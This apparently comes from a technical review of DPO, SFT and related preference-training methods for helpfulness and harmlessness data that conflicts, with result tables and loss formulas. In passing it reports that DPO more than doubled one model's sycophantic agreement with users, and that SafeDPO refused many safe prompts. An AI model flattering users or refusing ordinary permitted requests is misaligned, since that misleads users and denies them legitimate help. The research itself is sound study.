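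They also ran DPO on 2,000 pairs with identical ratings, where the labels should carry almost no information about quality. Llama's length-controlled win rate fell from 3.73% to 2.68% when both responses had high ratings and to 2.88% when both had low ones. Mistral's rose from 2.39% to 4.20% and 3.27%, respectively. These differences are too small to show clearly that uninformative labels do serious damage by themselves, at least in a short run.

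### DPO can fail on uniform data

In code completion, SFT has beaten DPO by a wide margin on data with no conflicting standards. Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder to fill a gap in a program, using SFT, DPO or ORPO on the same 100,000 pairs. The chosen response was always the code the developer had written. The rejected one was a plausible but wrong version from a GPT-5 model, usually with one invented name, such as a function that doesn't exist.

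ORPO, or odds ratio preference optimisation, adds a preference term to the SFT loss and needs no reference model:

$$L_{\text{ORPO}} = L_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right)\right], \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{P(y)}{1-P(y)}.$$

$P(y)$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the response's tokens, which avoids penalising long responses, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the preference term. The loss falls when the model makes the chosen response more probable and when it ranks that response above the rejected one.

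The main test, Delulu, contains gaps that invite invented names. The table shows the percentage of completions that matched the original code exactly.

| Model and test | Before | SFT | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Delulu | 45.9 | 58.7 | 13.3 | 59.7 |
| 7B, Delulu | 42.9 | 61.7 | 24.2 | 62.4 |
| 7B, Delulu, extra lines removed | 48.8 | 61.8 | 25.8 | 62.4 |
| 3B, random gaps in Python code | 41.7 | 41.7 | 47.2 | 40.2 |
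| 7B, random gaps in Python code | 34.6 | 44.9 | 8.7 | 46.5 |

DPO had the best score for the 3B model on random gaps, and the 7B DPO model beat the untrained model on four of nine tests. But on Delulu, DPO was far worse than no training.

Erfanian and colleagues attribute this mainly to DPO models writing past the end of the gap. The loss makes this plausible, because the chosen and rejected completions usually stop at the same point, which gives DPO little information about when to stop. SFT trains the model to stop there. But removing the extra lines raised the 7B DPO model's exact-match score by only 1.6 points, when it had been 37.5 points behind SFT. Edit similarity, which measures partial matches, improved more, from 0.36 to 0.62, but was still below SFT's 0.85. So the DPO model's remaining text was often wrong too.

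Likelihood displacement could explain the rest. The two responses share almost every token, and Yuan and colleagues found that DPO lowered the probability of the correct response under that condition. ORPO's SFT term counteracts this drop. But Erfanian and colleagues did not report the probabilities of the chosen responses, which would have settled the question. Adding an SFT term also doesn't always help. In chat experiments by Pang and colleagues, the Llama model had a length-controlled win rate of 9.37% with plain DPO, compared with 5.43% with ORPO and 4.25% with DPO plus an SFT term.

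The training settings are another possible cause. Erfanian and colleagues report a learning rate of 0.000005 for SFT, but no separate rate for DPO and no $\beta$. If DPO used the same rate, it was five times the highest rate that Pang and colleagues used for MixDPO. Erfanian and colleagues completed only four DPO and ORPO runs, presumably one for each method and model size, so they had little chance to tune the settings.

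SFT was unstable in this setting too. The 7B model scored 18.7% on Delulu with 5,000 training examples and 26.9% with 20,000, both far below the untrained model. With 50,000 it reached 61.7%, so an experiment that stopped at 20,000 would have wrongly suggested that SFT collapses on uniform data.

DPO can also fail for reasons unrelated to the preference data. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. DPO made this model worse than it was after SFT, although the same recipe did not harm an ordinary model. After the developers turned off two mechanisms that spread tokens evenly among the sub-networks, DPO on the same preference data improved the model.

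Making the data more uniform can reduce DPO's benefit. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compares the preference mix from the OLMo 2 project with single-pair datasets, in which one model wrote all the chosen responses and another wrote all the rejected ones. For Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, DPO on the OLMo 2 mix raised the average score over seven tests by 3.18 points. DPO on five single-pair datasets raised it by 0.55 points on average, and by 1.32 with the best of them. This comparison varies the sources of the responses, which is different from mixing preferences that have different aims. The result also differs from that of Geng and colleagues, who found that single-pair data worked as well as the OLMo 2 preference data for a 7-billion-parameter model.

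When all the data comes from a single pair of models, any accidental difference between the two also recurs throughout the dataset, and DPO may strengthen it along with the intended one. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that OLMo-3-7B's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after the DPO stage. Training only on pairs from one strong and one weak model raised the rate more than training only on pairs that a GPT model had judged.

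### Does SFT suffer from mixed data?

SFT might look more robust only because few people have tested it on mixtures. *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (Pant, 2025) trained OPT-350M, a small, old base model, on the helpful and harmless parts of HH-RLHF together. A reward model scored responses to 50 harmful and 50 ordinary prompts, and fixed cut-offs determined which responses counted as harmless or helpful.

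| Model | Harmless | Helpful | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42% | 22% | 32% |
| SFT | 48% | 56% | 52% |
| DPO | 36% | 46% | 41% |
| SFT, then DPO | 44% | 66% | 55% |

SFT on the mixture made the model more helpful and more harmless, while DPO alone made it more helpful but less harmless. This is weak evidence that DPO copes worse with mixed data, because the training setups also differed. SFT ran for two epochs and updated all the model's parameters, whereas DPO ran for one epoch and trained only LoRA adapters. DPO also started from a base model that had never learned to follow instructions, and the other comparisons of DPO with and without earlier SFT had already shown that this is a handicap.

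The sample is also small. SFT beat DPO by six harmless responses and five helpful ones. If we treat the prompts as independent samples for each model, the 11-point difference in combined scores has a standard error of about 7 points. The average reward on harmful prompts was almost the same for all four models, between −3.52 and −3.68, so the differences in harmlessness depend heavily on the choice of −3 as the cut-off.

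Pant blames noisy labels for part of DPO's weak result, and found many harmless pairs in which it was hard to tell which response was better. Pant didn't train either method on cleaned data, or on helpful or harmless data alone, so the results don't show how much the noise or the mix of aims hurt either method. SFT on helpful data alone might have scored above 56% on helpfulness, and SFT on harmless data alone above 48% on harmlessness.

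Adding a small, consistent dataset to a large and varied one seems to do SFT little harm. Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, had scholars of Islamic thought write or approve 2,782 answers that follow a particular ethical framework. They added these to about 2.9 million general SFT examples. Three of the scholars then compared the resulting model with one trained without the new answers. They preferred the model trained with the new answers in 51.3% of judgements and the other in 14.4%. The model trained with the new answers showed no broad loss of ability on standard tests.

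The same team then added 5,386 preference pairs to the DPO stage. The scholars preferred the new model in 28.0% of judgements and the old one in 20.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. The curated data made up nearly 3% of the DPO pairs but only 0.1% of the SFT examples, so each curated example had much more effect in SFT. This is a poor comparison of the two methods, though, because SFT came first and about nine tenths of the preference pairs had an expert-written answer as the chosen response. The DPO stage therefore mostly repeated material the model had already learned.

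Narrow data can be worse for SFT than varied data. Erfanian and colleagues trained the 7B code model on 16,000 examples from Python alone, and it scored 7.8% on Delulu and 1.9% on the Python part of the test. Training on the same number of examples from five other languages gave 31.9% overall and 20.6% on Python. Both models did worse than the original model, probably because 16,000 examples were too few, but the varied data clearly did less harm. The examples differed in language but shared the same aim, so this result is not evidence about conflicting aims.

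Of these comparisons, only the one by Thakkar and colleagues includes SFT controls trained on safety or helpfulness alone. Mixing the two harmed their Instruct model under SFT as well as DPO, but no one has measured how much SFT loses with other datasets or as conflict increases.

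## How can conflicting preference data be used with less damage?

Developers mostly deal with conflicting preference data by trying different mixtures. They choose the proportions using rules of thumb or large numbers of trial runs, according to *AutoMixAlign* (Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues, 2025). They usually run SFT before DPO. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (Fernando, Shen and colleagues, 2024) gives the open models Phi-3 and Llama 3 as examples of this order. Olmo 3 adds reinforcement learning after DPO.

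A new method is therefore worth using only if it beats a plain mixture with well-chosen proportions. Few papers make that comparison. Chen, Li and colleagues made the best one, training ordinary DPO at five weightings of two aims. Corrado and colleagues tried two plain mixtures. Papers on the other remedies for conflicting aims compared them with at most one plain mixture.

### Changing the proportions

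AutoMixAlign adjusts the proportions during training. It first trains a specialist model on each dataset with DPO and records the specialist's loss on every pair. It then trains one general model to solve

$$\min_\theta\;\max_i\;\frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{z\in D_i}\max\big\{L(\theta,z)-L(\theta_i,z),\,0\big\},$$

where $L(\theta,z)$ is the general model's DPO loss on pair $z$ and $L(\theta_i,z)$ is the loss of the specialist for dataset $D_i$. The difference between them is the excess loss. A pair stops affecting training once the general model does as well on it as the specialist, and training concentrates on the dataset with the largest average excess. One version of the method gives that dataset more weight in the loss, and the other draws more pairs from it. Both need to know only which dataset each pair came from.

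In the wifi example, this would stop the larger group of pairs from pushing the DPO model long after it had learned them.

Corrado and colleagues started from the fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B that the Zephyr project had used for DPO. One plain mixture pooled all the pairs, and the other drew equally from each dataset. The scores are averages over tests of chat, instruction following, coding and avoiding toxic text, with the choice of tests depending on the aims.

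| Training | Chat and code | Helpful and harmless | Chat, code and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 36.08 | 31.85 | 39.18 |
| DPO, pooled | 35.14 | 49.37 | 50.95 |
| DPO, equal shares | 35.47 | 53.21 | 44.96 |
| Average of the specialists' weights | 39.43 | 50.51 | 51.50 |
| AutoMixAlign, reweighting | 41.75 | 53.50 | 54.38 |
| AutoMixAlign, resampling | 40.19 | 53.81 | 53.18 |

Training on pooled chat and code preferences with plain DPO left the model slightly worse than before, and all of the damage was in coding. On MBPP, a test of short Python programs, the pooled model scored 37.8%, below both the chat specialist (44.6%) and the code specialist (52.2%). The mixed DPO model of Thakkar and colleagues also did worse than either of its parts. Chat and code preferences don't obviously contradict each other, though, so this kind of damage may not require conflicting labels. The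 damage also varied erratically with the mixture. Adding harmless pairs to the pool brought the MBPP score back up to 50.0%, but using equal shares of all three datasets lowered it to 27.7%.

AutoMixAlign takes about as much compute as two DPO runs, so a developer could instead train on both plain mixtures and keep the better model. The reweighting version beat that alternative by 6.3 points on chat and code and by 3.4 on all three aims. On helpful and harmless data, where conflict is most likely, it led by only 0.3 points, and drawing equally from the two datasets worked about as well. A wider search over proportions might have narrowed the other gaps.

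### Using safety labels to settle conflicts

If the data also records whether each response is safe, a fixed rule can settle conflicts before training. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, start with pairs labelled for helpfulness. They keep a pair if the chosen response is safe, swap the labels if only the rejected response is safe, and discard the pair if both are unsafe. They then train with DPO, and for pairs of a safe and an unsafe response they add a margin $M$ to the loss:

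$$-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta_w-\beta\Delta_l-M).$$

With the margin, training widens the gap for longer. Kim, Kim and colleagues prove that, in theory, the model that minimises this loss never gives an unsafe response and is otherwise as helpful as it can be under the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. The proof assumes that the reference model gives safe responses some minimum probability on every prompt.

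The models were trained on about 27,000 preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and tested on XSTest. XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about killing someone in a video game.

| Training | Harmless answers to unsafe prompts | Full or partial refusals of safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness labels | 14.5% | 0% |
| DPO, helpfulness labels, without pairs whose chosen response is unsafe | 26.5% | 0.4% |
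| DPO, harmlessness labels | 81.5% | 4% |
| SafeDPO | 100% | 12.4% |

Removing the pairs that conflicted with safety helped only a little. Those pairs contrast a tempting unsafe answer with a safe one, and swapping their labels keeps that contrast in the training data. However, swapping only changes which answer is preferred for a given prompt. It doesn't help the model tell a dangerous request from a harmless one that sounds similar, which probably explains why SafeDPO refused so many of the safe prompts.

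Human annotators gave SafeDPO's answers a safety score of 0.94, compared with 0.43 for the SFT model it started from. The helpfulness score fell from 0.87 to 0.50, though some of that drop would come from giving less help with harmful requests. The main comparisons don't include a DPO model trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels, so they don't show how much better SafeDPO's rule is than simply mixing the labels.

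Bi-factorial preference optimisation (BFPO) builds a similar rule into the loss. Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, rank safe and helpful answers first, then safe but unhelpful ones, then vague harmful ones, and detailed harmful ones last. The loss is the squared difference between $\Delta_h-\Delta_u$ and $t/\tau$, where $h$ is the more helpful response, $u$ is the less helpful one, and $\tau$ plays the role of $\beta$. The target depends on the safety labels $s$, which are 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe:

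$$t=\tfrac32 s_h-\tfrac12 s_u-\tfrac12.$$

The target is 1 if only the more helpful response is safe, ½ if both are safe, −½ if neither is, and −1 if only the less helpful one is safe. A negative target makes the model favour the less helpful response. For two safe responses, the loss is the same as in IPO.

After an SFT stage, Zhang, Torr and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on 30,000 helpful pairs from UltraFeedback and 30,000 safety pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. The last column gives the share of harmless responses to prompts designed to elicit harmful text.

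| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpful data only | 10.99% | 62.94% |
| DPO, safety data only | 4.34% | 96.91% |
| DPO, both | 14.71% | 39.71% |
| IPO, both | 13.15% | 89.76% |
| BFPO, both | 13.33% | 95.24% |

Plain DPO on both datasets gave fewer harmless responses than DPO on either one alone. This resembles the result of Thakkar and colleagues, but the helpful-only model was the published Zephyr model, which other researchers had trained, so differences in training other than the data may have affected the comparison.

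On the same mixture, changing only the loss from DPO to IPO recovered 50 of the 56 points by which BFPO beat DPO, without using the separate safety labels. IPO stops widening the gap between two responses once it reaches the target, so much of the damage may have come from DPO widening the gap too far for some pairs. However, the paper doesn't report how far each method moved the model, and a different $\beta$ might have helped DPO.

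The safety labels mattered more in a second experiment, which continued training Zephyr on about 1,500 prompts that had drawn harmful responses from it. The share of harmless responses rose from 63% to 74% with DPO, 73% with IPO and 89% with BFPO.

Part of BFPO's lead over the plain mixture could also come from sampling, because BFPO draws equal numbers of helpful and safety pairs for each training step. When Zhang, Torr and colleagues instead drew pairs at random from the combined data, the share of harmless responses fell by 4 points and the AlpacaEval score rose by 3. A plain DPO run with the same balanced batches would have been a fairer baseline.

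SafeDPO and BFPO both depend on the judgement that safety comes first. No such ranking exists when people want different things, such as long or short answers.

### Checking the data before training

Sometimes conflicts cancel out and need no treatment. In November 2026, Liu and Yan (2026), in *When Scores Conflict with Preferences*, proposed a way to check this in advance. Their data has a preference label for each pair and a separate score for each response, such as its length, correctness or safety. They turn the score into a cost $c$, which is higher for worse responses. In a conflict pair, the chosen response has the higher cost. Learning such a pair tends to raise the average cost of the model's responses, while learning any other pair tends to lower it or leave it unchanged. Liu and Yan therefore compare the two totals:

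$$\rho=\frac{\sum_{\text{other pairs}}\,[c(y_l)-c(y_w)]}{\sum_{\text{conflict pairs}}\,[c(y_w)-c(y_l)]}.$$

Suppose the harm is longer answers. In 600 conflict pairs, the chosen response is on average 150 characters longer than the rejected one, and in 400 other pairs it is on average 100 characters shorter. Then $\rho$, the total shortening divided by the total lengthening, is $40{,}000/90{,}000 \approx 0.44$, so DPO should make the model's answers longer. If $\rho$ is 1 or more, plain DPO should not cause this harm.

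When $\rho$ is below 1, the CoDPO method reduces the average weight of the conflict pairs to $\rho$, with the largest reductions for the most severe conflicts. If the cost still rises during training, CoDPO further reduces the conflict pairs' influence on training and increases that of the other pairs. The calculation assumes that training steps are small and that the model learns both kinds of pair equally readily.

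Liu and Yan tested the check by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on six datasets. It correctly predicted that DPO would raise the cost on five of them, where $\rho$ was between 0.40 and 0.80, and would not raise it on PKU-SafeRLHF. But the test was easy, because conflict pairs made up 56% to 71% of each of the five datasets and only 2.5% of PKU-SafeRLHF. Checking whether most pairs conflict would have given the same six predictions. The estimate of how much weight to keep was rougher. For one set of maths problems it was 0.80, but the cost stopped rising at a weight of about 0.50.

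A high $\rho$ predicts only that DPO won't raise the cost, so the trained model may still be unsafe. In the SafeDPO experiments, DPO on helpfulness labels from a smaller release of PKU-SafeRLHF produced a model that answered 14.5% of unsafe prompts harmlessly.

Liu and Yan's experiments also show that dropping every conflict pair can remove most of DPO's improvement in favouring the chosen response over the rejected one. Only 7% to 41% of that improvement remained on four datasets, and on a fifth the model ended up worse than before training. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) likewise found that conflicting pairs can be useful. Its method for choosing which pairs to label selected many of them, although nothing in the method explicitly favours conflict. Filtering by preference divergence improved DPO in the UltraFeedback experiments, but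 the researchers attributed most of the conflicts there to poor data.

Whether CoDPO works better than DPO is less clear. In the main comparison, training on HelpSteer2, a dataset of helpfulness ratings, raised the length measure by 59 characters with DPO and by 19 with CoDPO. Elsewhere the paper gives DPO's increase on the same dataset as 20 characters, although the score for learning the preferences is the same in both places. DPO's figures for the other three datasets are also lower there than in the main comparison. If the lower figures are right, CoDPO raised the length measure more than DPO did on three of the four datasets.

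*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) measures conflict more directly, by how often two reward models, one for each aim, agree on which response in a pair is better. Chance would produce 50% agreement, and a lower rate means stronger conflict. In one case with very little conflict, a method that adapts its training to the hardest combinations of aims produced nearly the same responses however the aims were weighted. A developer who finds high agreement can probably skip such methods.

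### Training with SFT and DPO together

Another option is to minimise a weighted sum of the two losses, $\lambda L_{\text{DPO}}+(1-\lambda)L_{\text{SFT}}$. As in ORPO, the SFT term counters likelihood displacement. It could also help when pairs with opposite labels cancel out.

Fernando and colleagues combined the losses for a different reason, which was to reduce forgetting. When SFT and DPO run one after the other on different data, the model forgets part of what it learned in the first stage during the second. They proved that for some datasets this leaves a gap that longer training never closes. They then trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on HH-RLHF and with SFT on instructions answered by GPT-4. With equal emphasis on both, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's responses to those in the HH-RLHF test data 65.6% of the time after separate stages and 84.2% of the time after joint training. MMLU scores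 were about the same, at 72.8% and 73.4%.

Joint training took up to 58% longer because every step needs the gradients of both losses. Fernando and colleagues offer two faster versions that use only one loss per step. ALRIGHT picks the loss at random, and MAXRIGHT picks the one that is further above its best value, after weighting. Their win rates were 85.8% and 86.1%, but the plain sum of the losses did best when the weight on DPO was 0.75, with 88.4%. The gain therefore came mostly from training on both losses together, however the steps were scheduled.

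This is good evidence about forgetting, but it doesn't show that joint training reduces conflict within the preference data. Every run used the same preference data, and none used only its helpful or only its harmless part. The paper's sequential method also runs DPO before SFT, the reverse of the usual order, which may exaggerate how much of DPO's effect a developer would normally lose. MixDPO combines the losses more selectively, switching to SFT for pairs with similar ratings.

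### Correcting for wrong labels

If labels are wrong at random and the error rate $\varepsilon$ is known, a corrected loss can undo the errors on average. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, mention earlier work on DPO that assumes such a known rate. Write $\ell(a,b)$ for the DPO loss when $a$ is the chosen response and $b$ the rejected one. A standard correction is

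$$L_\varepsilon=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(y_w,y_l)-\varepsilon\,\ell(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

The corrected loss, averaged over the random flips, equals the loss on the correct labels. With many labels for one prompt, the correction replaces $p'$, the observed share of labels favouring one response, with $(p'-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the probability that a label is flipped. If 80% of the correct labels favour refusing and 20% of all labels flip, the observed share is 68%, and the correction restores it to 80%.

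The same correction works only if every label has the same chance of being wrong, so it can make systematic conflict worse. Suppose a third of the pairs concern dangerous requests, and 60% of those pairs have helpfulness labels that favour complying. All the other labels are as the developer intended. Overall, 20% of the labels are unwanted, so the developer sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.2. On the dangerous requests, the correction raises the share favouring compliance from 60% to 67%, which strengthens the wrong majority. On the ordinary requests, where the labels are unanimous, it turns 100% into an impossible 133%, and the loss keeps falling without limit as the model widens the margin between the two responses.

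DPO-PRO, by Kim, Verma and colleagues, doesn't need a known error rate. For each pair, it needs an estimate $q$ of the probability that the first response wins, which can come from repeated labels or a reward model. Training then uses whichever probability within $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$ of $q$ gives the highest loss. (Here $\rho$ is a setting, not Liu and Yan's ratio.) This stops small majorities from turning into large ones. With $\rho=0.1$, the loss for a single pair is lowest at the reference model whenever the majority is below about 65%, and an 80% majority has the effect of a 67% one.

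That would help with close disagreements of any kind, but it resolves them by keeping the reference model's behaviour. It also doesn't help in the common case where each pair has a single yes-or-no label, because the loss is then identical to DPO's.

In a test on UltraFeedback with the small model Phi-3-mini, a reward model supplied the preference probabilities. The researchers mixed each probability with the probability of the opposite preference to imitate flipped labels. The table shows how often the reward model scored the trained model's response above the dataset's chosen response.

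| Training | No flips | 30% flipped | 60% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |

DPO-PRO helped most at 60% noise, where most labels were wrong. At 30%, plain DPO did better than every other version tested. In a second task, in which the model wrote reward functions for a public health programme, DPO-PRO won 63.9% of comparisons at 30% noise and DPO won 45.0%. Without noise, DPO won 55.0% and DPO-PRO won 35.3%. The noise affected all pairs at the same rate, so neither experiment tests conflict concentrated on one kind of prompt.

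### Changing the direction of each training step

When two aims conflict, a training step along their average gradient can improve one and harm the other. Chen, Li and colleagues try to prevent this with reward-free alignment for conflicting objectives (RACO). The method needs preference labels for each aim and a weight $w_i$ for how much the developer cares about that aim.

1. Compute the gradient $g_i$ of the DPO loss for each aim separately.
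2. Form the weighted average $g_0=\sum_i w_i g_i$, which ordinary DPO on a weighted mixture would use.
3. Look for a correction. Among all mixtures $G_p=\sum_i p_i g_i$, with non-negative weights $p_i$ that add up to one, find the one that minimises $G_p\cdot g_0+c\,\|g_0\|\,\|G_p\|$. This tends to favour the aim that $g_0$ serves worst. The constant $c$, between 0 and 1, limits the size of the correction.
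4. Reduce any $p_i$ that is larger than $w_i$ to $w_i$, so that the correction doesn't give an aim more weight than the developer did.
5. Add to $g_0$ a correction of length $c\,\|g_0\|$ in the direction of the resulting mixture, and move the parameters against the total.

For example, suppose a model has two parameters, the gradients are $(1, 0)$ and $(-0.5, 1)$, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and $c=0.8$. The third step gives $p=(0.11,\,0.89)$, and the fourth reduces it to $(0.11,\,0.20)$. For a small step, the two losses change by the following amounts, in units of the step size.

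| Direction | Loss for the first aim | Loss for the second aim |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | −0.70 | +0.15 |
| Corrected, without the limit in step 4 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| RACO | −0.74 | −0.41 |

The weighted average makes the second aim worse. The correction without the limit improves both aims equally, although the developer cares four times as much about the first. RACO improves both aims, and improves the first more. It does this partly by taking a step about 48% longer than the weighted average's.

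Chen, Li and colleagues tested RACO on 92,858 pairs of summaries, with human labels for quality and automatic labels that favour the shorter summary. The two labels disagree in 60% of the pairs. When DPO starts, they give exactly opposite gradients for such a pair, so no step can improve both quality and conciseness on it, and any joint gain has to come from the pairs where the labels agree. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B with quality weights of 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8. On held-out pairs, RACO gave a better trade-off than ordinary weighted DPO across this range. With a quality weight of 0.8 on the Llama model, every method improved quality, but only RACO also improved conciseness.

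The advantage was smaller when GPT-5.1 judged whole responses after training on BeaverTails. With equal weights for helpfulness and harmlessness, RACO won between 47% and 71% of comparisons in eight match-ups with two rival methods, and slightly less than half in three of them. The researchers also chose $c$ separately for different models, which gave RACO an opportunity for tuning that ordinary weighted DPO did not have.

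By RACO's convergence theorem, any point where RACO converges is also a point where the gradient of the ordinary weighted loss is zero. RACO therefore changes the path of training more than its possible endpoints. The path can still matter a great deal, because most runs stop early and a model can behave badly during much of training.

How often helpfulness and harmlessness need this kind of correction is uncertain. Bhandari and colleagues found that the gradients for the two aims were almost perpendicular in HH-RLHF. When gradients are perpendicular, a small step along their weighted average improves both aims, and RACO's correction mainly gives more weight to the neglected one. Better proportions in the data might have much the same effect.

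### Naming the aim in the prompt

A developer can also tell the model which aim applies. During training, each prompt could begin with a tag such as "Judge by helpfulness" or "Judge by harmlessness". The request for a methamphetamine recipe then becomes two different prompts. All the labels under the first tag favour the recipe and all those under the second favour refusing, so neither prompt has a 60/40 split for DPO to exaggerate. Because the score of a response can depend on the tag, one model can fit both sets of labels.

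The model still has to learn to use the tag. If the tag accounts for a tenth of the squared length of the feature vector, the two versions of a request have a similarity of $k=0.9$, which made learning very slow in the wifi example. The model may therefore need many examples to learn to use a short tag in front of a long conversation.

Chen, Li and colleagues list several methods that train a single model with the aims or their weights as part of the input, but did not test these methods. Tags might add little when the request already shows which aim applies, as it usually seems to in HH-RLHF.

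Tagging also requires a record of the aim behind each label. A developer who pools two datasets has this record, but one who uses anonymous labels from people with different tastes does not. In that case, knowing which labels came from the same person would help more than tags or AuxDPO.

Finally, somebody has to choose the tag when the model is in use. Users who can select "helpfulness" can ask for the recipe. If the developer always selects "harmlessness", the person who forgot their own wifi password may get a refusal. A separate classifier could choose the tag for each request, but it would have to distinguish the two wifi requests, which was already difficult for the model.
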